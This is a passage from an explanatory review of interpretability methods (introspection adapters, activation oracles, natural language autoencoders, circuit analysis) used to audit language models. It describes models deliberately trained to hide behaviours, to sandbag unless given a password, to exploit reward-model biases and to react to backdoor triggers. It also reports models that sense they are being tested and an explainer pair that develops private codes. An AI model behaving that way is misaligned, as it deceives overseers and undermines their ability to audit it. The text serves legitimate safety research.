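The rank-one adapter with B = (1, 2, 0) and A = (2, 0, −1), where A is the thin matrix from the LoRA formula, shows how this could work. On the input (1, 5, 2), A gives 2 · 1 + 0 · 5 − 1 · 2 = 0, so the planted change has no effect. Now suppose that the shared adapter (the "reporting adapter"), acting in an earlier layer, shifts this input to (2, 5, 2). A then gives 2, and the layer's output changes by 2 · B = (2, 4, 0). If B is the pattern for basketball, later layers can turn it into the word "basketball". The reporting adapter has then made the model use B without decoding it.

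Goel and colleagues similarly suggest that a model can reveal a hidden behaviour by triggering some variant of it. They also tested models with a different kind of trigger, an invisible character called a zero-width space. The reporting adapter wasn't trained on this trigger, but it still scored 4.66 with the character at the start of the prompt and 4.58 with it at a random position. So the adapter can't depend on imitating the phrase about the SEP code. It could still have found a more general way to bring out the topic, and the test covered only one new kind of trigger.

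The adapter's failure to report triggers fits this explanation. Goel and colleagues retrained it on the same models to report the three-digit trigger instead of the topic. It got none of 100 right in any of the five base models, which is no better than guessing. In the small example, triggering the weight change adds B to the activations, but not A, which determines what the change responds to. Goel and colleagues compare the task to recovering a password from its hash, a scrambled version that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. They call this explanation partly speculative. LoRAcles, which receive many of a weight change's input patterns directly, could name some triggers, but these were kinds of content rather than arbitrary digits.

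Getting the model to release a hidden topic is enough for an auditor who only wants to find it. Whether a method works by release matters more if we want to know whether the model can explain what its weights compute, because such a method can reveal what a planted change produces without revealing when or how the change produces it. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their adapter works mainly on weights or on activations.

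### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, use the same kind of loss with larger models and much more varied behaviours. They built 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories. Some bring up tidal pools in every conversation, always choose the cheapest home, play down fire risks, or add errors when asked to fix spelling. Others answer maths questions correctly only if the prompt contains a password. The labels are first-person descriptions, and the questions are general, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics. Most of the experiments use Llama 3.3 70B.

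Shenoy and colleagues also tried to remove clues in the training data that could make the test too easy. For example, they rewrote answers that stated the rule the model was supposed to follow, and they mixed ordinary chat into several of the datasets. This partly addresses the worry that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually obvious traces.

They also added a second stage of training to reduce invented reports. They held back 10% of the fine-tuned models from the first stage, had the adapter describe them, and asked an AI judge to score each description from 1 to 10. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The better description had to score at least 7, and the worse one at least 2 points less. Other pairs matched the true description with a description of an unrelated behaviour. The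 second stage made reports more accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of model.

An AI investigator with the introspection adapter succeeded 59% of the time on AuditBench, the set of 56 models trained to hide a planted behaviour. Its success rate was 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that uses the model's internals. The investigator made ten guesses about each model and was counted as successful if any of them was right, so an auditor would still have to work out which guess to believe. Without an investigator, the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

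Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on models that differed more from its training data.

| Models | What the reports revealed | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nine that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher | The loss of refusals, at least once in seven of the nine | The cipher |
| One that exploits the biases of an automatic scoring model | 16 of its 52 planted behaviours, against 2 without the adapter | The goal of getting high scores |
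| Two that deliberately underperform on tests | Some kind of underperformance, in 33.0% of answers | When they underperform |

In each case, the reports were better at describing what the model does than when or why it does it. The researchers aren't surprised that the reports left out the cipher, because its name appeared only in users' messages, which the models never learned to write. The second result is better than it may look, because the adapter had learned to report only one behaviour per model.

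### Why a small adapter is enough

Introspection adapters work better on larger models. On new behaviours from familiar categories, the share of correct descriptions rose from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

The adapter can be very small. For Qwen3-14B, Shenoy and colleagues added one fixed pattern to the activations at a single layer, which made correct reports 2.38 times as common as with no adapter. A rank-one adapter in a single layer did 68.9% as well as a rank-16 adapter in every layer. They conclude that training mostly elicits an ability the model already has. One fixed pattern can hold little of a procedure for decoding hundreds of different weight changes, so the model's own layers must do most of the decoding. This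 agrees with Betley and colleagues' finding that models can sometimes describe a tendency learned in fine-tuning without being trained to describe it. The results are equally compatible with the idea that the adapter releases a behaviour and then names it. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that their models introspect in the strict sense of having privileged access.

An introspection adapter differs from a LoRAcle mainly in that it becomes part of the fine-tuned model, which runs with its planted change in place. A LoRAcle receives a compressed adapter as input and describes it without running the model it came from. Because the fine-tuned model helps produce the introspection adapter's report, anything it has learned about concealment can influence that report. Goel and colleagues point out that the added adapter could interfere with the change it is supposed to describe, and that the model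 has no access to its original weights for comparison.

### False reports

When Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to the original Llama model, which had no planted behaviour, the model's answers often wrongly described it as having behaviours from the training set. Every model in that set had a planted behaviour, so the adapter was never trained on a model for which "nothing unusual" was the right description. The usual measure of success, the share of answers that describe the planted behaviour correctly, doesn't reveal this problem because, as Shenoy and colleagues note, it counts only true positives.

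The results for the two underperforming models show how much false reports matter. The UK's AI Security Institute produced these models for an exercise in which none of ten detection methods reliably identified such models. With the introspection adapter, 33.0% of their answers claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8% of the answers from AuditBench models that don't underperform. If these rates apply and one model in ten underperforms deliberately, a single answer that claims it raises the probability that the model does so from 10% to only 19%.

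Even this may overstate the evidence. The answers copied the format of the training set, typically claiming that the model would answer questions on some subject wrongly unless the user gave a password. Neither model used such a password. The adapter may have detected deliberate underperformance and described it in the only terms it had been trained to use, or it may have reacted to something else these models shared with the underperforming models in its training set. Shenoy and colleagues say they can't rule out the second possibility, partly because they had no harmless models as controls.

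The mix of training models also affects what the adapter reports. When Shenoy and colleagues included harmless roles, such as a safety-minded medical expert, the adapter's average rate of correct reports on one group of misbehaving AuditBench models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that so many harmless examples trained the adapter not to predict harmful behaviour. If so, its reports depend partly on what was common in training, as well as on the model it is attached to.

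An adapter can also detect some behaviours that were already in the original model, which matters because fine-tuning accounts for only a small part of what most language models have learned. Shenoy and colleagues used two AuditBench models as the originals, planted other behaviours in copies of them, and trained adapters to report only those other behaviours. With the adapters attached, 8% and 10% of the original models' answers named the AuditBench behaviour, compared with none before. The rates were 22% and 26% when they instead planted the AuditBench behaviours after training the adapter.

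### Making more training models by averaging

Every training example for a reporting adapter is a whole fine-tuned model, so examples take a lot of compute to produce and the adapter is trained on the same ones repeatedly. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) trained an adapter on 520 of Shenoy and colleagues' models based on Qwen3-14B. By step 300, the adapter had been trained on each model about 18 times and had begun to memorise them. Its training loss fell below 0.01, but its accuracy on AuditBench stopped improving and then declined slightly.

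WaXup creates additional examples without any more fine-tuning. It takes two fine-tuned models with weights θ₁ and θ₂ and forms the weighted average

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. A language model combines the two descriptions into one, which becomes the label. If θ₁ makes a model bring up tidal pools, θ₂ makes it play down fire risks, and λ is ½, the new model should do some of both, and the adapter learns to report both. With short labels, one can instead keep both descriptions and weight their losses by λ and 1 − λ.

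Averaging the weights of two networks can easily destroy what the networks compute. The network halfway between two versions of the absolute-value network always returned zero, because the same neurons computed different things in each version. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point largely avoid this problem, since their neurons usually keep the same functions. Earlier research found that averages of such models tend to behave like mixtures of the originals.

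When averaged models made up 75% of the training examples, the share of correct reports on AuditBench rose by 4.7 percentage points. Boëlle and colleagues give this as a relative gain of 31%, which implies an increase from about 15% to about 20%. In a separate test on language tasks, adding random noise to the weight differences didn't produce the same benefit, so the improvement probably comes from the averaged models themselves and not just from more varied inputs.

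In the hardest part of AuditBench, where models learned the behaviour from documents and learned to hide it through preference training, the gain was only 0.36 points. Averaging models recombines their existing behaviours but can't create new ones. Boëlle and colleagues think these models may be too different from the training models for mixtures to help much. Their method doesn't depend on how the reader works, and they suggest trying it with LoRAcles too.

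### Learning from other interpretability methods

Planted behaviours provide labels for what a model does, but not for the steps in between. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, get labels for some of those steps from existing interpretability methods. If T(M, q) is a method's answer to a question q about a target model M, they fine-tune an "explainer" model to minimise the average of

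−ln p(T(M, q) | q),

where p is the probability that the explainer gives to that answer. They use three kinds of question.

1. What does a feature represent? A tool called a sparse autoencoder splits the target's activations into many features, and automatic methods have already labelled these by looking at the texts that activate them. The explainer gets the feature's direction as one extra token and has to write the label.
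2. What would happen if someone changed an activation? The researchers run the target on "Paris is the capital of", replace some activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and record whether the answer changes from "France" to "Italy". This is activation patching. The explainer has to predict the outcome.
3. Did part of the input matter? The target answers a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: B". The explainer has to predict whether the target's answer would change without the hint, and to what.

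Li and colleagues trained several models to explain features of Llama-3.1-8B. An AI judge scored the models' descriptions against the features' existing labels. Raw activations from ordinary text have no labels, so another model used each description to predict how strongly the activation's direction would be active on each word. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the true values. Both scores are out of 100.

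| Explainer | New features | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Copy the label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Llama-3.1-8B explained itself better than either a same-sized model from another family or its own 70-billion-weight relative could explain it. Li and colleagues see this as evidence of privileged access. But the closely related Llama-3-8B explained it just as well, so an explainer benefits from having activations similar to the target's, even if it is a different model. The 70-billion-weight model also did much worse, scoring 63.9 on new features, before the researchers gave it a head start in converting the target's activations into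 its own. Song and colleagues had already used similarity to explain why models succeed at predicting themselves.

The target model's advantage was largest when training data was scarce. With 0.8% of the training features, or 1,024 per layer, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score on new features, while Qwen3-8B reached 35%. Needing less training data could be useful because labelling features is expensive.

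For the other two questions, the target was Qwen3-8B, and an answer counted only if every part of it was right.

| Explainer | Effect of changing activations | Effect of removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (the target itself) | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Removing the hint changed the untrained model's answer in about half of the cases, but the model predicted a change in only 8.6% of all cases. Training corrected most of this underestimate. However, an explainer that started as Qwen3-8B may be able to answer the multiple-choice question itself, with and without the hint, and report whether its answers differ. The prediction would be useful, but it would explain little about how the hint affected the answer.

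Li and colleagues acknowledge that none of this is self-explanation in the strictest sense. The labels describe the original model, but fine-tuning changes the explainer slightly. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B therefore predicts what Qwen3-8B would have done before fine-tuning, and it may predict its own current behavior less accurately. They consider it more useful to explain the original model than the fine-tuned one.

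### Descriptions that beat their training labels

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, avoid changing the model at all. To describe an activation pattern h, they replace one token in a prompt that asks for its meaning with

f(h) = αh + b,

and the frozen model writes the description. Training sets only the number α and the pattern b. If h = (0.6, 0.8), α = 5 and b = (1, −2), the model receives (4, 2). For Llama-3.1-8B, α and b together contain 4,097 numbers. A larger version adds a low-rank matrix, like the one in LoRA, to the formula.

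Pepper and colleagues trained these small adapters on labelled features and tested the descriptions in two ways. For the generation score, a language model writes texts that match a description, and the score measures how many of them activate the feature. The detection score measures how well the description helps a model recognise existing texts that activate the feature, and a perfect score is 1. Each method had six attempts per feature. The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B.

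| Source of the description | Generation score | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| The existing labels (used to train the adapters) | 50.0% | 0.673 |
| Those labels plus five paraphrases | 60.4% | 0.701 |
| The model without an adapter | 48.1% | 0.538 |
| The larger adapter | 69.7% | 0.747 |

One feature shared the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet" with 50 others. Only 2% of texts written from this label activated the feature. The adapter described it as definitions of event listeners and callback functions (code that runs when something happens, such as a click), and every text written from that description activated it. The advantage is less consistent for smaller models. On one set of features from Llama-3.1-8B, the best adapter matched but did not beat the existing labels' detection score of 0.722, although adapters did better on generation.

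A student can be more accurate than its teacher if the teacher's mistakes are random. Suppose that for x = 1, 2 and 3 the true values are 2, 4 and 6, but the labels are 3, 3 and 6. The best straight line through the labels gives 2.5, 4 and 5.5, and its total error is 1, compared with 2 for the labels. Pepper and colleagues think their adapters improve on noisy labels in this way. But if every label is 1 too high, the line is also 1 too high, and more data won't fix it. An adapter trained on automatic labels could likewise correct occasional bad labels but still learn any systematic mistakes the labelling method makes.

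Most of the fall in training loss has little to do with the feature being described. In experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, adapters reduced the loss on new features from 4.83 to 1.62, and about 85% of this came from b, which is the same for every feature. Given a pattern of zeros, the adapter produced a generic description typical of its training data. It had largely learned what descriptions look like, which a weight reader can also learn without reading any weights. The generation score is better evidence that a description fits its feature, since texts generated from a generic description would rarely activate the right feature.

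More flexible adapters could also memorise more. One with 16.8 million trained parameters reached a loss of 0.64 on its training features but 1.74 on new ones. Pepper and colleagues trained adapters on patterns for Wikipedia topics and tested them on features. On one set of features, the smallest kind of adapter got a generation score of 39.3%, the model without an adapter got 30.1%, and the most flexible kind got 22.1%.

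The small adapters can reveal steps that a model doesn't write down. For example, Llama-3.1-8B completes "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens", without mentioning Plato. On 500 such questions, the adapter named the missing intermediate step at least once in 91.0%, compared with 56.4% without training. But it made ten attempts at every layer and every word. On questions where both methods succeeded, only about 4% of the adapter's descriptions contained the right name, so someone who didn't already know to look for Plato would have to sort through many wrong descriptions.

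### How far a measured error rate applies

Unlike ordinary self-explanations, trained ones can come with an estimate of how likely they are to be right, because researchers can hold back some cases with known answers from training and count the model's mistakes on them. But this estimate may be far too high for other kinds of cases. Shenoy and colleagues' adapters for Qwen3-14B, trained on seven categories of behaviour, correctly described 64.4% of new behaviours from those categories, but only about 10% on AuditBench.

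More varied training only partly reduces the gap. Training on seven categories instead of one raised accuracy on familiar kinds of behaviour from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, accuracy rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that developers who worry about a particular kind of failure should include examples of it in the training set. This doesn't help with failures that nobody has thought of. Leaving whole categories out of training and testing on them, along with models that have nothing to report, would give a better estimate of accuracy on such failures.

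Even a low error rate can produce many false reports if an auditor asks enough questions. Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a model had a given behaviour, and it was over 90% accurate. If it wrongly answers yes 10% of the time, asking about 1,000 behaviours that the model doesn't have would produce about 100 false alarms. The adapter is therefore better suited to checking a few specific suspicions.

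The type of label also limits what a report can establish. Researchers know what a planted behaviour is because they trained it in, but the label may omit side effects. A feature's label is another model's guess from examples. The outcome of an activation patch is a measurement, so researchers can check a trained model's prediction by doing the patch. Li and colleagues say trained reports always need this kind of checking when the stakes are high, and are useful mainly because they are fast to obtain.

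## Explaining activations instead of weights

Pepper and colleagues' adapters describe activations, as do a growing number of other methods. In this section, an activation means the whole list of numbers that a layer passes on at one token. Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion weights, but this list has only 4,096 entries, so another model can easily process it all at once.

Each activation also comes from a known input. If researchers run a model on a French film review, they can use the review to answer questions such as which language the text is in. A program can do this for millions of texts, so training examples are much easier to get than pairs of weights and explanations. Anyone can also check a description that says the text mentions a king by reading the text. But this tests only what the description says about the text, which may be very little of what the model did with it.

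### Asking questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to answer questions about the original models' activations. An activation v enters an oracle in the same way as a direction token enters a LoRAcle. If h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder token, the step is:

h ← h + |h| · v/|v|

If h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 2), then h has length 5 and becomes (3, 9).

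The oracles were trained on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about an instruction the model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its tone was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to write up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations, and the answers could be taken from any text.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on fine-tuned models that keep secrets, although the oracles had never trained on activations from fine-tuned models. In the game Taboo, a model gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

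Oracles often give wrong answers because their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that asking the same question repeatedly helps. On a Taboo task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the answers that at least eight of ten attempts agreed on raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases.

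Scoring only an oracle's yes-or-no answers can also make it look worse than it is. In a test of whether a model was flattering the user, the original oracle scored 50%, the same as guessing, because it tended to answer "no" whatever the question. But the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" separated flattery from non-flattery with an AUROC of 0.83. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that an activation can contain a concept that the oracle doesn't put into words, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that it is absent.

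*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (Steinhardt, 2025) proposes training assistants on tasks that require knowledge of a network's internal structure, such as predicting the result of an intervention or finding the neurons to remove to turn a behaviour off. The labels for these tasks are measurements, like those Li and colleagues used to train models to predict the effects of changed activations. The assistant might still be as hard to understand as the network, so Steinhardt wants to build in a way for people to see what it has learned. His example is the Predictive Concept Decoder, in which one part compresses activations into a short list of concepts and another answers questions from that list alone. People can read the list to see what an answer was based on, but they still have to trust that the concepts are named correctly.

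### From an activation to text and back

Questions only reveal what somebody thought to ask about. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) instead write an open description of an activation, and their main training needs no correct descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA uses three copies of a language model:

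1. The target model, which stays fixed, reads a text. Researchers record an activation h from one of its layers and rescale it to length one.
2. The verbalizer receives h in place of one token in its prompt and writes an explanation z of a few hundred words at most.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads z and outputs an estimate ĥ of the activation.

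Training lowers the average squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction:

L = average of |h − ĥ|².

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure how good the reconstructions are by comparing L with V, the error from always guessing the average activation. The fraction of variance explained is 1 − L/V. For h = (0.6, 0.8) and ĥ = (0.8, 0.6), the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the average squared distance L were also 0.08 and V were 0.4, the fraction would be 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 0.8.

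The reconstructor learns by ordinary training, with z as the input and h as the target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

L does not require the text to be readable. When the verbalizer started as a plain copy of the target, it wrote nonsense, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text, and first trained both models on these summaries. This brought the fraction of variance explained to 0.3–0.4. Joint training, with a penalty that kept the verbalizer close to its starting point, then raised it to 0.6–0.8. So the readable style of an NLA's explanations, and perhaps some of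 their content, comes from another model's guesses about what models think.

### What the explanations have revealed

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation where it switched to Russian, the NLA's explanations referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka and well before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples. A confirmed prediction like this is better evidence for the explanations than their plausibility.

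Researchers can also test an explanation by editing it. Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's explanation of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse (and "habit" to "house"), ran both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often wrote "mouse" or "house". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the rhymes were odd.

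NLAs also helped in an audit of a Claude Haiku 3.5 variant trained to exploit supposed biases of automatic scoring models, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind these habits without seeing the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so it may have drawn on the planted knowledge in its own weights as well as on the activation. The choice of layer also mattered, since NLAs for a later layer named some of the biases but not the motive.

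Another use is to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested. NLA explanations suggested such suspicion on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate tended to fall when researchers made test questions more realistic, as expected if the explanations track the model's suspicion. But a conversation counted as suspicious if any of 50 randomly chosen tokens showed a sign of suspicion, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the rates only for comparisons.

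### Invented details

NLA explanations often contain false claims about the text. For a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, an explanation named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more accurate than specific ones, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore look for themes that recur across explanations and confirm them by other methods.

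Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. For each NLA, the source text contradicted or did not support more than 75% of the claims in the explanations. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation contained three different names, all wrong. The 75% may overstate the problem, because a correct claim about what the model expects next would also count as unsupported if the text didn't imply it.

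Using the same explanations, another model picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. An explanation can therefore be useful for prediction even if most of its claims have no support.

It isn't clear whether more training makes the problem worse. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in Anthropic's runs, but when Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims by adding a reward for statements that a judge could verify from the text. Explanations became vague when they used this reward throughout training, so they added it only for a short final phase. The reward can't directly correct false claims about the model's thoughts, because the judge can't verify them.

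### Good reconstruction from false statements

Šekrst and Geld object that reconstruction only tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation. A false text can pass this test if the reconstructor has learned to associate it with the right activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar result from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying what the activations contained.

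*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested individual claims by changing one at a time. Let r be the quality of the reconstruction, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A claim is "grounded" if replacing it with a false alternative lowers r by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, if changing "mirror" to "lamp" lowers r from 0.84 to 0.83, the claim about the mirror isn't grounded.

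On a released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B, r averaged 0.84, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto hid the content words, so it seems to rely on the gist of the text. The 2% is a lower bound, because the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The verbalizer may also be only part of the problem, since a probe trained directly on the activations recovered specific facts about three times less accurately than the gist, which suggests that the activations didn't contain many of the specifics.

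Dingeto found a different failure in small artificial settings where the true content of every activation was known. The verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, which were false statements that the reconstruction depended on. For example, the verbalizer might write "mirror" whenever the activation stood for a sword, and the reconstructor would learn to turn "mirror" back into the activation for a sword. Private codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbalizer, the share of coded statements that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect.

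Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so they concluded there was little evidence of codes. Their tests would catch a code that depended on exact wording or order, but if "mirror" were a code for "sword", its French translation might still work. The independent reconstructor is a better test for that kind of code. So far, though, the clearest evidence of private codes comes from toy settings, and the failure Dingeto demonstrated in a released NLA is a different one, reliance on gist.

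Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the target model instead of the verbalizer. During the target's training, small added classifiers read chosen facts from its activations, and the target is rewarded for keeping those facts easy to read. In the artificial settings, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. With Pythia-160M, a small language model, the share of stated words that were true rose from 6% to 44%. A separate probe was much more reliable, so Dingeto recommends checking the verbalizer's claims against probes. RECAP covers only facts that somebody chose in advance, and adding it to a finished model requires further training. It also doesn't ensure that the model uses the facts it stores.

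An explanation can be true and useful without lowering the reconstruction error. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The explanation "horizontal" rules out the last two. If the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. Without the explanation, the same guess has errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. No other guess of length one does better in either case, so the explanation earns no reward.

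Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor uses the explanation to help remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either (1, 0) or (0, 1), the word "horizontal" identifies (1, 0) as the original. On three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information and limited the growth of unsupported claims. It still rewards any text that helps predict the activation, including false text.

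### Whether descriptions add anything to the input

Even a true description may tell us nothing that we couldn't have learned by reading the input. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined tests from earlier research, with questions such as which currency a country uses. A Llama model trained to read activations got 64% right on average, and so did the same model without that training when given only the text and the question. Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. Answers based on the reconstructed text were often about as good as answers from the activations, so a model trained to read activations could succeed by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge.

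To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and sports, and trained models on their biographies. The target model then read a text naming one of these people, and the verbalizer answered questions about that person from the target model's activations.

| Did the target train on such biographies? | Did the verbalizer? | Correct answers, by type of question |
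|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0% |
| yes | yes | 15–33% |
| no | yes | 12–45% |

The last row should be zero if the verbalizer only translates what the target knows. Each question in the last two rows had at most ten possible answers, so the verbalizer probably got some right by guessing. But a guess from the verbalizer's own list of answers isn't a reading of the target's activations either.

Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of the test, using invented people but real foods, sports and countries. Their oracles had never trained on these people and had to name details such as a person's favourite food when the input contained only the person's name. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models, up from 5% without oracle training, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles must have got some of this information from the activations, since it was in neither the text nor their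 training. The low scores are hard to interpret because the fine-tuned models themselves answered open questions well but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

Bazzani and Mossing also found information that a model doesn't readily report. They asked Qwen3-8B about a writer's native language, a blogger's age or when a book was written. For almost every wording of the questions, it was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, was much better at answering from the text alone. The descriptions therefore revealed something about Qwen3-8B, but someone who only wanted the answer could have asked a better model. Performance on the historical period declined after the first 100 training steps, even as reconstruction continued to improve.

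### What activations leave out

Even a perfect description of an activation covers only one input, so it can't explain the weights. For example, in the earlier network with the extra neuron ReLU(x − 1000), the activations for x = 3 would be the same if that neuron's bias were −10.

Activation methods come closest to describing weights when researchers apply them to activation differences between a fine-tuned model and its original, like those that Minder and colleagues measured. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recovered the secret word from most of their Taboo models this way. But each difference shows the effect of the changed weights on only one prompt, so this method can also miss backdoors. Running more prompts helps, but describing every token takes a lot of compute, since an NLA generates hundreds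 of tokens for each activation.

Descriptions of activations have also done poorly at predicting what a model would do with a different input. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which several activation methods, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour. In their own test, a judge read NLA explanations to decide whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor their improvements to the method raised the judge's accuracy. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

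Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs can't currently show which algorithms a model implements. In one case, they rigged a calculator to return 492 instead of 491, and Opus 4.6 used it but reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool. The researchers had to use circuit tracing, the method used in the 36 + 59 example, to find out how that earlier result reached the answer. The tracing showed that the model had drawn on both its own result and the calculator's, but more strongly on its own.

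## Taking weights apart and testing the parts

Circuit tracing could settle how the model arrived at 491 because researchers can test its results by changing the network. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's algorithm from its parts, usually works this way. Researchers propose what a part does, predict what will happen if they change or remove it, and then make the change. They don't need weights paired with correct explanations, because the network's response shows whether the prediction was right.

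Ablation, which means removing a part to see what it did, can test the explanation that h₂ handles the negative inputs in the two-neuron network for the absolute value. If the explanation is right, setting h₂ to zero should leave the output for x = 3 unchanged and change the output for x = −3 from 3 to 0, and it does. The same ablation refutes the explanation that h₂ is a spare copy of h₁, which predicts no change for either input. The vague explanation that h₂ "matters for some inputs" would also have passed, so passing is good evidence only for explanations that make specific predictions.

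### A network that adds by rotating

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this for almost a whole network. Their transformer has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. It adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means that if the sum is 113 or more, the answer is the sum minus 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to add nearly all the others too.

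Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compare its algorithm to reading a clock. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. The network places each number a on a circle, at an angle of w times a, and represents it by cos(wa) and sin(wa). It then adds the angles of a and b with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

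sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

On a clock, w is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their cosines are 0.5 and 0, and their sines are −0.87 and 1. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 · 0 − (−0.87) · 1 = 0.87 and a sine of (−0.87) · 0 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.5, which are the cosine and sine of 30°, or one o'clock.

To turn this into an answer, the network scores every candidate c with a third identity:

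cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) · sin(wc)

| Candidate answer to 10 + 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | −1 |

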